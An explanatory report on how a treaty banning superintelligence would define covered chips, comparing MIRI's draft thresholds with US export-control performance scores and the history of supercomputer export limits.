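# Which processors a ban on superintelligence would cover: performance thresholds, older chips and consumer GPUs

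## What must a ban define before it can cover a processor?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI that would be substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Some researchers expect that building one with present methods would lead to human extinction, and in late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely. To enforce a ban, inspectors need something they can find and count, and detailed enforcement proposals tend to focus on computer chips. These proposals must specify which chips they cover, because the processor in an AI data center and the graphics processor in a games console do much the same arithmetic at very different speeds, and many machines fall between them.

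### Why a ban would act on chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the case for monitoring chips in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes a full draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. AI systems improve through more computation and better algorithms. Algorithms are hard to track because they are only knowledge and code, whereas computation needs equipment. Training, the process that adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well, has taken thousands of expensive, specialized chips for each leading model. Nvidia designs the vast majority of these chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for making the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company,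 ASML, builds all of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their circuits. Scher and colleagues concede that China has its own emerging supply chain, but they still judge that governments could monitor production.

The authors use computation as a stand-in for what a trained system can do, which they would prefer to limit directly. Nobody can confidently predict a system's capabilities before training, but anyone with the specifications can estimate how much computation a run will use.

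Someone also has to check where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses two ways to do this. Inspectors can visit data centers, which could start immediately, or a mechanism built into the chip can report its location. Both methods require a list of the chips to look for.

Any such list will become outdated as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²² operations would, in a little over four years, match what 10²⁴ operations achieve today. They expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and they doubt that governments could or should monitor them. Their draft therefore restricts research into better training methods as well as hardware,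 and a threshold based on today's processors will remain adequate only while the research restriction holds.

### How to describe what a processor can do

A graphics processing unit (GPU) performs many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers designed it to draw images, but it also suits neural networks, which mostly multiply and add large tables of numbers. "AI accelerator" is the wider term for any chip that speeds up this work, including data-center GPUs and chips that don't derive from graphics hardware, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Phones and laptops have a small accelerator called a neural processing unit (NPU), usually as one block inside a larger chip.

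A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, and the speed of a chip is the number it can perform per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, a data-center GPU often used as a reference for comparing chips, can perform about 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, one H100 would need 117 days to perform 10²² FLOP and 32 years to perform 10²⁴. In training, a chip reaches only part of its specified speed, and Scher and colleagues regard half as realistic but optimistic.

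A chip's speed depends on the number format it uses. In a 16-bit format, each number takes up sixteen binary digits. Many newer chips can also calculate with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but take up less space, and the speed typically doubles each time the length halves. A rule that sets a speed threshold without specifying a format is therefore ambiguous. For training runs, Scher and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower the total by switching to shorter numbers.

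Fast arithmetic is of little use if data reaches the chip's arithmetic units too slowly. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip moves data between its memory and those units. Data-center accelerators achieve high bandwidth with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) placed beside the processor. Links between chips matter for a similar reason, because a large training run spreads one model over many chips that constantly exchange results. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster links than inference, which means running a finished model. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could use this difference by requiring slow cables, so that the chips could run existing AI systems but not train new ones.

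### MIRI's draft and its units

MIRI published its draft agreement in November 2025. The agreement would start with the United States and China, and other countries would join later. The first two countries would jointly control a Coalition Technical Body responsible for the technical definitions.

The draft agreement sets three limits on training. A developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to report it in advance and obtain approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The draft prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP. It also prohibits post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP. For models older than the agreement, all new training counts as post-training. Scher and colleagues included the post-training limit because, by mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released many of them openly. Governments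 cannot recall those models, but they could stop people from making large modifications to them.

The top limit is strict by industry standards. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its V3 model, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a level at which they do not expect models to be dangerous with current algorithms, and left some room for the algorithms to improve. They present all their numbers as best guesses that need further study.

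To connect these limits to hardware, the draft sorts chips into nested categories and attaches different duties to each.

| Category | Test | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced computer chip | Made on a 28-nanometer process or a more advanced one | Countries in the agreement need authorization to sell even non-AI chips of this kind to outsiders; trade among themselves stays free |
| AI chip | Designed primarily for AI, with GPUs, TPUs and NPUs as examples | Monitoring of production, tracking of sales and transfers, a presumption against sales to outsiders |
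| Covered chip cluster | A group of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents | Registration, placement in a declared facility, inspection of use |

The 28-nanometer figure refers to a manufacturing generation that chipmakers reached around 2011, and smaller numbers mean newer generations. The outer category therefore includes the main processor of practically every phone, laptop and console now on sale. But nearly everything in the agreement that would affect an owner or a manufacturer depends on whether a processor also counts as an AI chip.

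The draft's unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, which Scher and colleagues define as 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit format "or" a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824. TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The two definitions are equivalent for the H100, since 989 times 16 is 15,824. They can give different results for a chip whose speed does not double when the bit length is halved, and the draft does not specify which would then apply.

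A closely related text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for a halt. Its definitions of advanced chips and AI chips match the paper's word for word, but its figures for the H100-equivalent, 990 trillion FLOP/s and a TPP of 15,840, are slightly rounder, differing by a tenth of one percent. The website's version covers clusters based only on computing speed, while the current version of the paper also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount on 16 H100s. MIRI reports in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that it made this change to close a loophole for distributed training.

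The two versions also describe the restricted research differently. The website's list includes training methods for "widely available or consumer hardware". The paper refers instead to distributed methods that would allow people to develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities. Under either wording, the ban would guard against uncontrolled processors partly by stopping people from learning how to use them.

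### What counts as an AI chip

The draft defines AI chips by their purpose, as "specialized integrated circuits designed primarily for AI computations". The definition includes GPUs, TPUs, NPUs and other accelerators, and may also cover hardware that people can effectively repurpose. A bracketed note leaves the precise definition to an annex that does not yet exist.

A gaming graphics card fails the test of purpose because its makers designed it primarily to draw games, yet it is a GPU and owners can readily repurpose it. Designers did intend the NPU in a phone for AI, but it is usually a small part of a circuit that mainly does other things, and the definition leaves unclear whether the part or the whole counts. It is also uncertain whether consoles are covered. Scher and colleagues defend their cluster limit by remarking that nobody would cross it by accident with a few old gaming consoles,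 which makes sense only if a console's chip adds something to the total.

The paper acknowledges that "there isn't a bright line" between AI chips and other chips, and proposes to rely on the combined capacity of a cluster instead. Chips that could train or run AI would need monitoring if together they exceed the limit. This is reasonable for the articles that deal with clusters, but it doesn't help with the articles that apply to individual chips. The article on production requires monitoring of all newly made AI chips until they reach a declared cluster. Read literally, this would leave no lawful route from the factory to a home computer for gaming cards, if they count as AI chips. The draft also restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips, which could cover the design of next year's phone processor if having an NPU makes it an AI chip.

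Scher and colleagues clearly do not want that outcome. The article on clusters lets small numbers of AI chips stay outside declared facilities, and its commentary mentions monitoring chip sales above one H100-equivalent. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 describes the thresholds as a way to prevent the training of superintelligence while leaving out most household and personal use. But the one-H100 figure appears only in the commentary, and the treaty text sets no minimum performance for an AI chip.

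One reason to leave the definition of an AI chip to an annex is that chips change faster than treaties do. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons likewise left the details of inspections to later agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A detailed definition in the main text would also make it easier for manufacturers to design chips that fall just outside it. But the draft gives each country 120 days after entry into force to find and register its clusters, and a country can't calculate the size of a cluster without knowing which chips count, so the annex would have to be ready on the first day. Later corrections could also be slow, because the head of the technical body may make emergency changes to the training limits, the size of covered clusters and the boundaries of restricted research, but not to the definition of an AI chip.

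### The choices left to an annex

Drafters must decide what the annex will measure. A definition based on purpose would exempt most ordinary electronics, but it would depend on the manufacturer's intent or product description. Operations per second are easier to establish, but they don't account for the memory and links that determine how well chips work together. The annex could also use physical features. Scher and colleagues observe that inspectors could recognize current AI chips by their large amounts of HBM and specialized circuits for multiplying matrices, and could easily tell them from smartphone chips. Recent gaming cards have the matrix circuits but use another kind of memory, so the two features give conflicting results for them.

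A ban must also set a performance threshold. MIRI's *Summary* puts the H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, a gap narrow enough that a modest change in the threshold could bring in many household machines. A single household machine is too slow to threaten the training limits, since a processor one-tenth as fast as an H100 would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10²² FLOP and about 320 years to reach 10²⁴. The concern is many such machines working together, so the right threshold depends on whether the rule applies to each chip or to a group.

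A rule for single chips is easier to apply at factories and customs, but it doesn't cover a warehouse full of processors that each fall just below the threshold. A rule for groups can be applied to the warehouse, if inspectors can find it, without affecting someone who owns one fast graphics card. Each chip still needs a score, because a group's capacity is the sum of its chips' scores. Scher and colleagues calculate this sum in TPP, the measure the US Commerce Department uses in its export controls.

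## How do US export rules turn a chip into a number?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that writes and enforces US export controls, has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. A year later, it replaced its original definition of those chips with a test based on how fast a chip calculates, how much silicon it uses to do so, and whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centers (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Anyone with the manufacturer's specifications can check the first two with arithmetic, but deciding what a chip is for takes judgment. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) contains the same definitions and thresholds.

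### From speed to a score

The score counts multiply-accumulates, the steps in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total (D = A × B + C). BIS uses the term MacTOPS for the number of these steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second at its theoretical peak. The formula for total processing performance (TPP) is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

The 2 in the formula is there because datasheets, by industry convention, count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. So 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed the manufacturer already publishes, and an exporter only has to multiply it by the bit length. An H100 can perform 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, or 990 trillion FLOP/s. Multiplying 990 by 16 gives 15,840.

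The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. Chips often keep the running total in a longer format to limit rounding errors, but this doesn't affect the score.

Multiplying by the bit length puts the common AI formats on the same scale. Nvidia specifies 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100 on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, which matches the 16-bit result to within rounding. The Bureau of Industry and Security's technical notes give a similar example, in which a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

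Other formats can give very different scores. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* listed the specifications of Nvidia's H20, a data-center chip for the Chinese market, before its release. The H20 scores 2,368 at both 8 and 16 bits. At 64 bits, a format that scientists use for simulations, it performs only 1 trillion operations per second and would score 64. The rule takes the highest score over all formats, so a designer can't get a chip a low score by making it slow in only some of them. The annex to MIRI's draft treaty could use the same rule to choose between the draft's two definitions of an H100-equivalent.

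The most common mistake in these calculations involves sparsity. Some Nvidia chips can skip half of the multiplications if at least two of every four numbers in a table are zero, and datasheets often print the doubled speed that results. BIS counts only the speed on dense tables, where the chip skips nothing. For the H100 at 16 bits, the doubled figure is 1,979 trillion operations per second and the dense figure is 990 trillion. Tom's Hardware mistook the dense figure for the doubled one, halved it and got a TPP of 7,912. This did not change whether the chip needed a license, because 7,912 is still far above the threshold. But in a treaty that measures clusters in H100-equivalents, the same error would shrink a limit of 16 H100-equivalents to eight actual H100s.

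### Performance density

Performance density is TPP divided by the total area, in square millimeters, of a chip's logic dies that have non-planar transistors. A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits, and one chip may contain several. Non-planar transistors rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat, and manufacturers typically use them at 16 nanometers and below. According to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, a BIS official clarified in November 2023 that the whole area of each such die counts, including caches (small, fast memories built into the die). Separate memory stacks, such as HBM, do not count. For a chip with only flat transistors, the formula gives no density because there is no area to divide by.

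The H100 has one logic die of 814 square millimeters, so its density is 15,840 divided by 814, or about 19.5. CSET describes density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is, because newer designs and manufacturing processes fit more operations per second into the same area. The proxy is imperfect because density is calculated for the product as sold, and a manufacturer can lower it by disabling part of a very advanced die. Nvidia's H20 uses the same die design as the H100 but has much less of its arithmetic capacity available, so its density is 2.9.

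### The thresholds and what they were for

The rule sorts products into three groups.

| | Full license | Lighter control | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed or marketed for data centers | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Everything else |
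| Not designed or marketed for data centers | Never | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP below 4,800 |

A data-center chip that meets the conditions for both kinds of control needs a full license. BIS presumes that it will deny the license for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The lighter control is a license exception that requires an exporter to those countries to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days while officials decide whether to object.

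According to CSET, BIS officials probably wanted to reach data-center chips with a TPP as low as 1,600, because they feared that Chinese companies would buy weaker chips in larger numbers. But a threshold of 1,600 alone would also have caught discontinued data-center chips and consumer gaming chips, which the government didn't want to control. The density test exempts the old chips because they need a lot of silicon for their speed, and the purpose test exempts most gaming chips.

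The Bureau of Industry and Security explains the density thresholds mainly as a defense against buyers combining many small data-center chips to equal a restricted one. The thresholds set a minimum area of silicon for an uncovered chip. A data-center chip with a TPP just under 2,400 stays outside the rule only if its density is below 3.2, which requires about 750 square millimeters of logic, nearly as much as an H100. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 needs a density below 1.6, which requires about 3,000 square millimeters. If the rule had only a TPP threshold of 4,800, a buyer could match one H100 with four small chips. With the density test, it takes ten small chips, each with a TPP just under 1,600, or seven large ones just under 2,400. Buyers can still combine chips this way, but doing so requires more silicon, electricity and connections.

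Gaming chips get faster with every generation, and BIS wrote the exemption for other chips so that its thresholds would not cover more and more of them. But it kept an upper limit of 4,800, which some gaming cards already exceeded in 2023.

### Deciding what a chip is for

"Designed or marketed" is a broad test because either condition is enough. According to CSET, BIS and companies' lawyers would consider a press release or datasheet that recommends a chip for data centers as evidence of marketing, and a feature that only a data center needs, such as a socket for very fast connections, as evidence of design. Thea Kendler, then the assistant secretary for export administration, said that technical characteristics could make an item a data-center product even if the manufacturer did not market it as one.

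Because of this judgment, the rules treat two Nvidia products with the same type of die differently. The L4, a data-center card, has a TPP of 1,936 and a die of 294 square millimeters. Its density is about 6.6, so it needs a full license. The GeForce RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, needs no license because its TPP is below 4,800. Tom's Hardware says a version of the gaming card with a passive heatsink, which relies on a server's fans for cooling, would count as a data-center product whatever its name.

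An export rule can work with such distinctions because it regulates a sale by a company that has marketing material, engineers and a reputation with regulators. A treaty that bans superintelligence must also cover chips that people already own, and the seller's intention is weak evidence of what an owner will do with them. The physical features that BIS considers, such as cooling and connections, would be more useful to a treaty inspector than the marketing, although owners can change some of them, for example by replacing a heatsink.

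### Four data-center chips

The H100, A100 and V100 are successive generations of Nvidia's main data-center chip, introduced in 2022, 2020 and 2017. Their speeds and die areas in the table are Nvidia's specifications for the versions that fit its multi-chip servers. The H20's speed comes from the list in Tom's Hardware.

| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | TPP | Logic die (mm²) | Density | Result of the 2023 test |
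|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 990 | 15,840 | 814 | 19.46 | Full license |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | Full license |
| V100 | 125 | 2,000 | 815 | 2.45 | Not covered |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | Not covered |

The A100 exceeds the TPP threshold by 4 percent and the density threshold by 2 percent, which suggests that BIS chose both numbers with this chip in mind. An exporter who entered half the chip's speed by mistake, as Tom's Hardware did with the H100, would get a TPP of 2,496 and a density of about 3, and would wrongly place the A100 under the lighter control.

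The density test exempts some discontinued chips, such as the V100. The V100 is well above 1,600, but at that speed it would need a density of 3.2 to be covered. The H20 is much closer to being covered, at 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, because Nvidia designed it to fit under the rule.

The two chips that the US rules don't cover still have scores, so a treaty could count them toward a cluster's total. Under MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, a cluster would be covered if it had 17 H100s, 51 A100s or 127 V100s. If the annex used the US test to decide which chips count toward that total, V100s would not count, and a cluster could contain any number of them.

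### Boards, computers and factories

Companies can't avoid the thresholds by dividing a fast chip into pieces on the same circuit board. US export law defines "integrated circuit" broadly enough to include several packaged chips bonded to one board, and CSET explains that exporters must calculate TPP and density for the whole board. Two V100s on one board would have a TPP of 4,000. Their density would stay at 2.45 because the silicon area doubles along with the speed. The board would come under the lighter control. A third V100 would raise the TPP to 6,000, and the board would need a full license.

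The rules do not add up performance much further than this. Tom's Hardware lists the H20 for a server assembly with eight chips, which together have a TPP of almost 19,000, but it scores each chip separately, presumably because each sits on its own removable module. For complete computers, the Bureau of Industry and Security checks whether any single integrated circuit inside exceeds the limit. The rules therefore don't cover a server full of uncovered chips, or a warehouse full of such servers.

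Scoring is also harder before a chip is finished. CSET notes that a die can have a higher TPP when it leaves the factory than after packaging, because manufacturers often reduce its performance during testing. When a package combines several dies, each die scores lower than the finished product. A factory that makes chips for other companies has usually had to rely on the customer's description.

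In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dealt with this problem by reversing the burden of proof. Factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip meets the full-license thresholds and is for data centers. They can overcome the presumption with a statement of TPP and density from an approved designer, or by showing that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and to 40 billion in 2029. A factory estimates the transistor count by multiplying the die area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimeter. The estimate may be well above the true count, so a chip that passes on this estimate is safely below the limit.

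A treaty could use the same approach, because inspectors at a factory can measure a die without trusting the customer's datasheet. But a transistor count is only a rough guide to speed, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has continued to adjust the procedure. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, gives designers in countries that need a license for these chips fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

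### What TPP does not measure

TPP measures a chip's capacity for arithmetic. It doesn't reflect the size or speed of the chip's memory, its links to other chips, or the speed that programs actually achieve on it.

The H20 shows how much the score leaves out. Its TPP is only 15 percent of the H100's, but Tom's Hardware lists it with 96 gigabytes of memory, 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and chip-to-chip links of 900 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's specifications give the standard H100 less memory (80 gigabytes), less bandwidth (about 3.35 terabytes per second) and links of the same speed. The L20, another data-center card for China, has a TPP of 1,912, about a fifth lower than the H20's. Yet it has half the H20's memory, less than a quarter of its memory bandwidth and none of the fast links.

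Memory bandwidth matters most when a finished model produces text. For each new piece of a word, the chip has to read essentially all of the model's numbers from memory. If a model takes up 40 gigabytes and serves one user at a time, the H20 can read it about 100 times per second and the L20 about 22 times. The arithmetic units of both chips are idle for much of that time. Serving many users at once keeps those units busier and makes TPP matter more, but two chips with similar TPP scores can still differ several times over in practical value.

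TPP's omission of memory and links between chips matters less for a limit on training. MIRI's draft limits the total number of operations in a run, and no chip can exceed its theoretical peak, so TPP gives an upper bound on what a known set of chips can contribute in a month. Chips fall well short of their peak speed in training, so inspectors who rely on TPP would overestimate many clusters, especially those with slow links, but would not underestimate any if the specifications are reported honestly. They could still underestimate a cluster's ability to run dangerous models that already exist, because memory may be the main constraint on that work.

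TPP also counts short and long formats as equally useful once their speeds are multiplied by bit length. BIS's example gives the same score to 600 trillion 8-bit integer operations and 300 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations. Integer arithmetic is good for running finished models, but developers normally train in floating-point formats. A chip with only integer units could therefore have a high score but be of little use for training. The formula also doesn't account for a processor's main function, and some general-purpose processors exceed a threshold that BIS wrote for AI accelerators.

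BIS has begun to supplement its performance measure with limits on memory bandwidth. Its original 2022 definition also included the speed of links between chips, but the agency dropped that criterion in 2023. It has since put a separate control on HBM sold on its own, based on bandwidth per square millimeter. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) makes certain chips eligible for case-by-case review, instead of a presumed refusal, when US exporters want to send them to China. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Applicants must also report the chip's link speed, its peak power consumption and the amount of memory in its package. An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment, so the agency no longer relies entirely on manufacturers' published specifications.

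### Whether an imperfect threshold is good enough

Experience since 2023 offers some evidence that a threshold can work despite these faults. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss a proposed security processor that would let governments verify how owners use AI chips. This scheme also needs a list of relevant chips, and they point to the US definition as a proof of concept. They write that the 2023 version "appears to have successfully covered the relevant chips", citing the shift from legal circumvention to widespread smuggling. Buyers have little reason to risk smuggling if they can lawfully buy something nearly as good.

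That assessment looks somewhat generous given the H20. The chip's slow arithmetic made it a poor substitute for an H100 in large training runs, but its memory made it a strong chip for running models. The 2023 thresholds therefore restricted training more effectively than other uses. Aarne and Petrie do not recommend copying the US numbers into an international agreement, and expect governments to monitor and renegotiate any threshold as technology changes.

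Aarne and Petrie are also relaxed about chips below the threshold because they expect developers with much more computing power to stay ahead and use their stronger systems for defense, even though better algorithms will let people with little computing power build more capable systems. An agreement would then only have to govern the most advanced models of the day. This reasoning does not apply to a ban like MIRI's draft, under which nobody may train those stronger systems. The safety of a threshold under such a ban depends on how much the uncovered chips can do in absolute terms.

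## Why do performance lines keep being redrawn?

The United States used performance thresholds to control computer exports long before it applied them to AI chips. Between 1991 and 2002 it raised its threshold for supercomputers almost a thousandfold, mainly because ordinary computers kept reaching it. The AI chip rules have also changed because Nvidia has designed chips to fit just under the limits and because the government has changed its mind about what China may buy. A ban on superintelligence would face some of the same pressures, but its inspectors could not respond by raising the threshold.

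### From supercomputers to desktops

Until the mid-1980s, American companies needed government approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. Personal computers made this impractical, because manufacturers around the world were making millions of them and selling them through many dealers. In January 1985 the Commerce Department stopped controlling the first group of these machines, including IBM's PC-XT. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) tell this history in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense departments.

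Officials then had to decide which computers were still worth controlling. The United States and Japan first kept a joint list of about ten supercomputers by name. In 1991 they replaced it with a threshold of 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. A computer's MTOPS score resembled TPP because it depended mostly on how many operations the processors could perform per second and how long the numbers were. The score left out software, so it was easy to calculate but only a rough guide to performance on a given task. Officials scored a whole computer with all its processors, whereas BIS today scores a single chip or circuit board.

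McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress, trace the later increases.

| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The 1991 and 1994 figures defined a supercomputer. The later ones are thresholds above which civilian buyers in about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India, needed a license. Military buyers faced lower thresholds until August 2000. From 1996 to 2002 the civilian threshold rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months. Under a policy set out in the Federal Register (2000), the Clinton administration reviewed it every six months to keep up with faster microprocessors. An appendix to the National Academies'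 *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them.

Export thresholds can fall behind ordinary computers, as one did when Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer aimed at graphic designers, in the summer of 1999. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a group of countries that included China. The slowest G4, with a 400 MHz processor, scored 2,469 MTOPS, according to manufacturers' estimates in *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO (now the Government Accountability Office). Intel's fastest Pentium III for ordinary PCs then scored 1,710, about 15 percent below the threshold. Apple used the restriction in a television advertisement, which claimed that the government had classified a personal computer "as a weapon"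 and joked that Pentium PCs were harmless, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4*.

The rule was milder than the ban that press accounts then and since describe. GAO explains that a civilian sale at this level needed only a notification, after which four government departments could object, while a military sale needed a license. But for a company that sells through shops, notifying the government of each foreign buyer in advance may have been almost as bad as a ban. Asiaweek's *iMac, G3, But No G4?* (1999) reported in October that the computer was missing from Apple's product launch in Hong Kong, and blamed the export rules. President Clinton had decided in July to raise the notification threshold to 6,500 MTOPS, but the 1997 law imposed a six-month wait on such increases, and Apple's new computer arrived during the wait.

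The administration told Congress that it could not find any level of performance below which computers had no significant military use, so it was not arguing that computers like the G4 were harmless. Computers in the range it was about to release were powerful enough for aircraft design, radar and submarine-hunting sensors. According to GAO, officials raised the thresholds because computers in this range were "so widely available that they are uncontrollable". Manufacturers expected servers with four and eight Pentium III processors to reach 6,250 and 12,251 MTOPS by July 2000, so the government set the new thresholds at 6,500 for military buyers and 12,300 for civilian ones.

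The last increase relied on a forecast that turned out to be wrong. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that 190,000 MTOPS corresponded to a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which the government expected to become a popular product. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined the case for this increase. IT World Canada reported that the auditors found only one of ten companies surveyed had such a server, and that they called the decision "analytically weak". The government had raised the threshold further than it needed to keep up with ordinary hardware.

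By then, many experts no longer trusted the measure itself. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had linked ordinary computers into clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS, when the license threshold for a single machine was 28,000. India had shown the same weakness years earlier. Its weather bureau received an American Cray supercomputer in 1986 under safeguards that kept other scientists away from it, so Indian engineers built their own machines from chips they could buy freely. In 1992 they introduced a 64-processor machine with a peak speed of 1.5 billion operations per second, or roughly 1,500 MTOPS, almost eight times the threshold at the time.

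The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with a measure that counts only floating-point operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. This measure suited scientific computing but was a poor fit for AI. Nvidia's H20 would score very low because it is so slow at 64-bit operations. When the bureau set controls on AI chips in 2022, it needed a score that included operations on shorter numbers.

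### When is a computer controllable?

Goodman and colleagues argued that a threshold can work only within a certain range. The lower limit is the performance of the fastest computer that either is already in the target countries or cannot realistically be kept from spreading by governments. The upper limit is the lowest performance needed for the military work that the controls are supposed to prevent. If the lower limit rises above the upper limit, no threshold can achieve its purpose.

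To find the bottom, they considered how difficult it would be to keep track of each computer:

- **Numbers sold.** A manufacturer can follow a dozen machines but not tens of thousands. Companies' estimates of where tracking became difficult ranged from about 200 machines to several thousand.
- **Size.** A small computer is easy to move and needs no special room, cooling or power supply.
- **Price.** Below about half a million dollars, many university and company departments could buy a computer from their own budgets, so the market was much larger.
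- **Ease of upgrading.** A buyer could order a small version under the threshold and add processors later, without telling the manufacturer. One Cray model accepted new processors while it was running.
- **Dealers.** When a computer passes through resellers, no single company follows it from the factory to the user.
- **Age.** A large second-hand market appears two or three years after a product's launch, and manufacturers lose track of where the machines go.

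In mid-1995, they put the bottom of the range at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997. Military uses that needed more than this began to cluster at around 7,000. The range was therefore narrow, and its bottom was expected to pass the start of this cluster soon, although another group of uses began at 10,000. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) repeated the exercise in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* and concluded that the controls were still viable but much weaker. They found it increasingly difficult to name an extremely important application that a hostile country was likely to pursue and that enforceable limits on computing power would seriously hold back.

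GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) identified a weakness in the test. Goodman and colleagues asserted that the cost of controlling computers below their lower limit was no longer tolerable, but never calculated that cost. GAO also found that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the foreign market, and that Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom had similar controls. China and Russia could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without restrictions. So calling a computer "uncontrollable" was partly a judgment about how much trouble the government was willing to cause its own industry. Goodman and colleagues acknowledged that the tolerable cost is subjective and depends on how dangerous people think an unwanted export would be.

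### The AI chip rules since 2022

Unlike the supercomputer thresholds, the AI chip rules have moved in both directions.

| Date | What officials tested | Result for Nvidia's chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Arithmetic score of 4,800 and link speed of 600 GB/s | A800 and H800 stayed outside the rule because of slower links |
| October 2023 | TPP, performance density and data-center purpose | A800 and H800 needed a license; H20 stayed outside because of slower arithmetic |
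| April 2025 | Memory and link bandwidth as high as the H20's | H20 needed a license |
| January 2026 | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | H200 became eligible for case-by-case review |

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that exceeded both limits. BIS included link speed because large training runs depend on it. Nvidia's A100 had links of 600 gigabytes per second, and the H100 had 900. Nvidia produced the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with links of 400 gigabytes per second but the same arithmetic speed in the formats used for AI. Good engineers could work around the slower links. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which would have exceeded the limit in MIRI's draft, on 2,048 H800s.

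According to CSET, BIS concluded that chips with slower links, such as Nvidia's A800 and H800, could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS dropped the link-speed test in 2023, and the new rule covered both chips based on arithmetic speed alone. Nvidia then designed the H20, which kept the fast links and memory but reduced arithmetic speed to just below the threshold for the lighter control. Nvidia also made a slower version of a gaming card for China, the RTX 4090D.

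How much Chinese buyers lost in this trade depends on what they planned to use the chips for. *The H20 Problem*, from the US think tank IFP, puts the H20 about 20 percent ahead of the H100 at inference. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H20 is one-sixth as powerful as the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. The two figures are compatible because the H20 has about one-sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed, but inference often depends more on memory.

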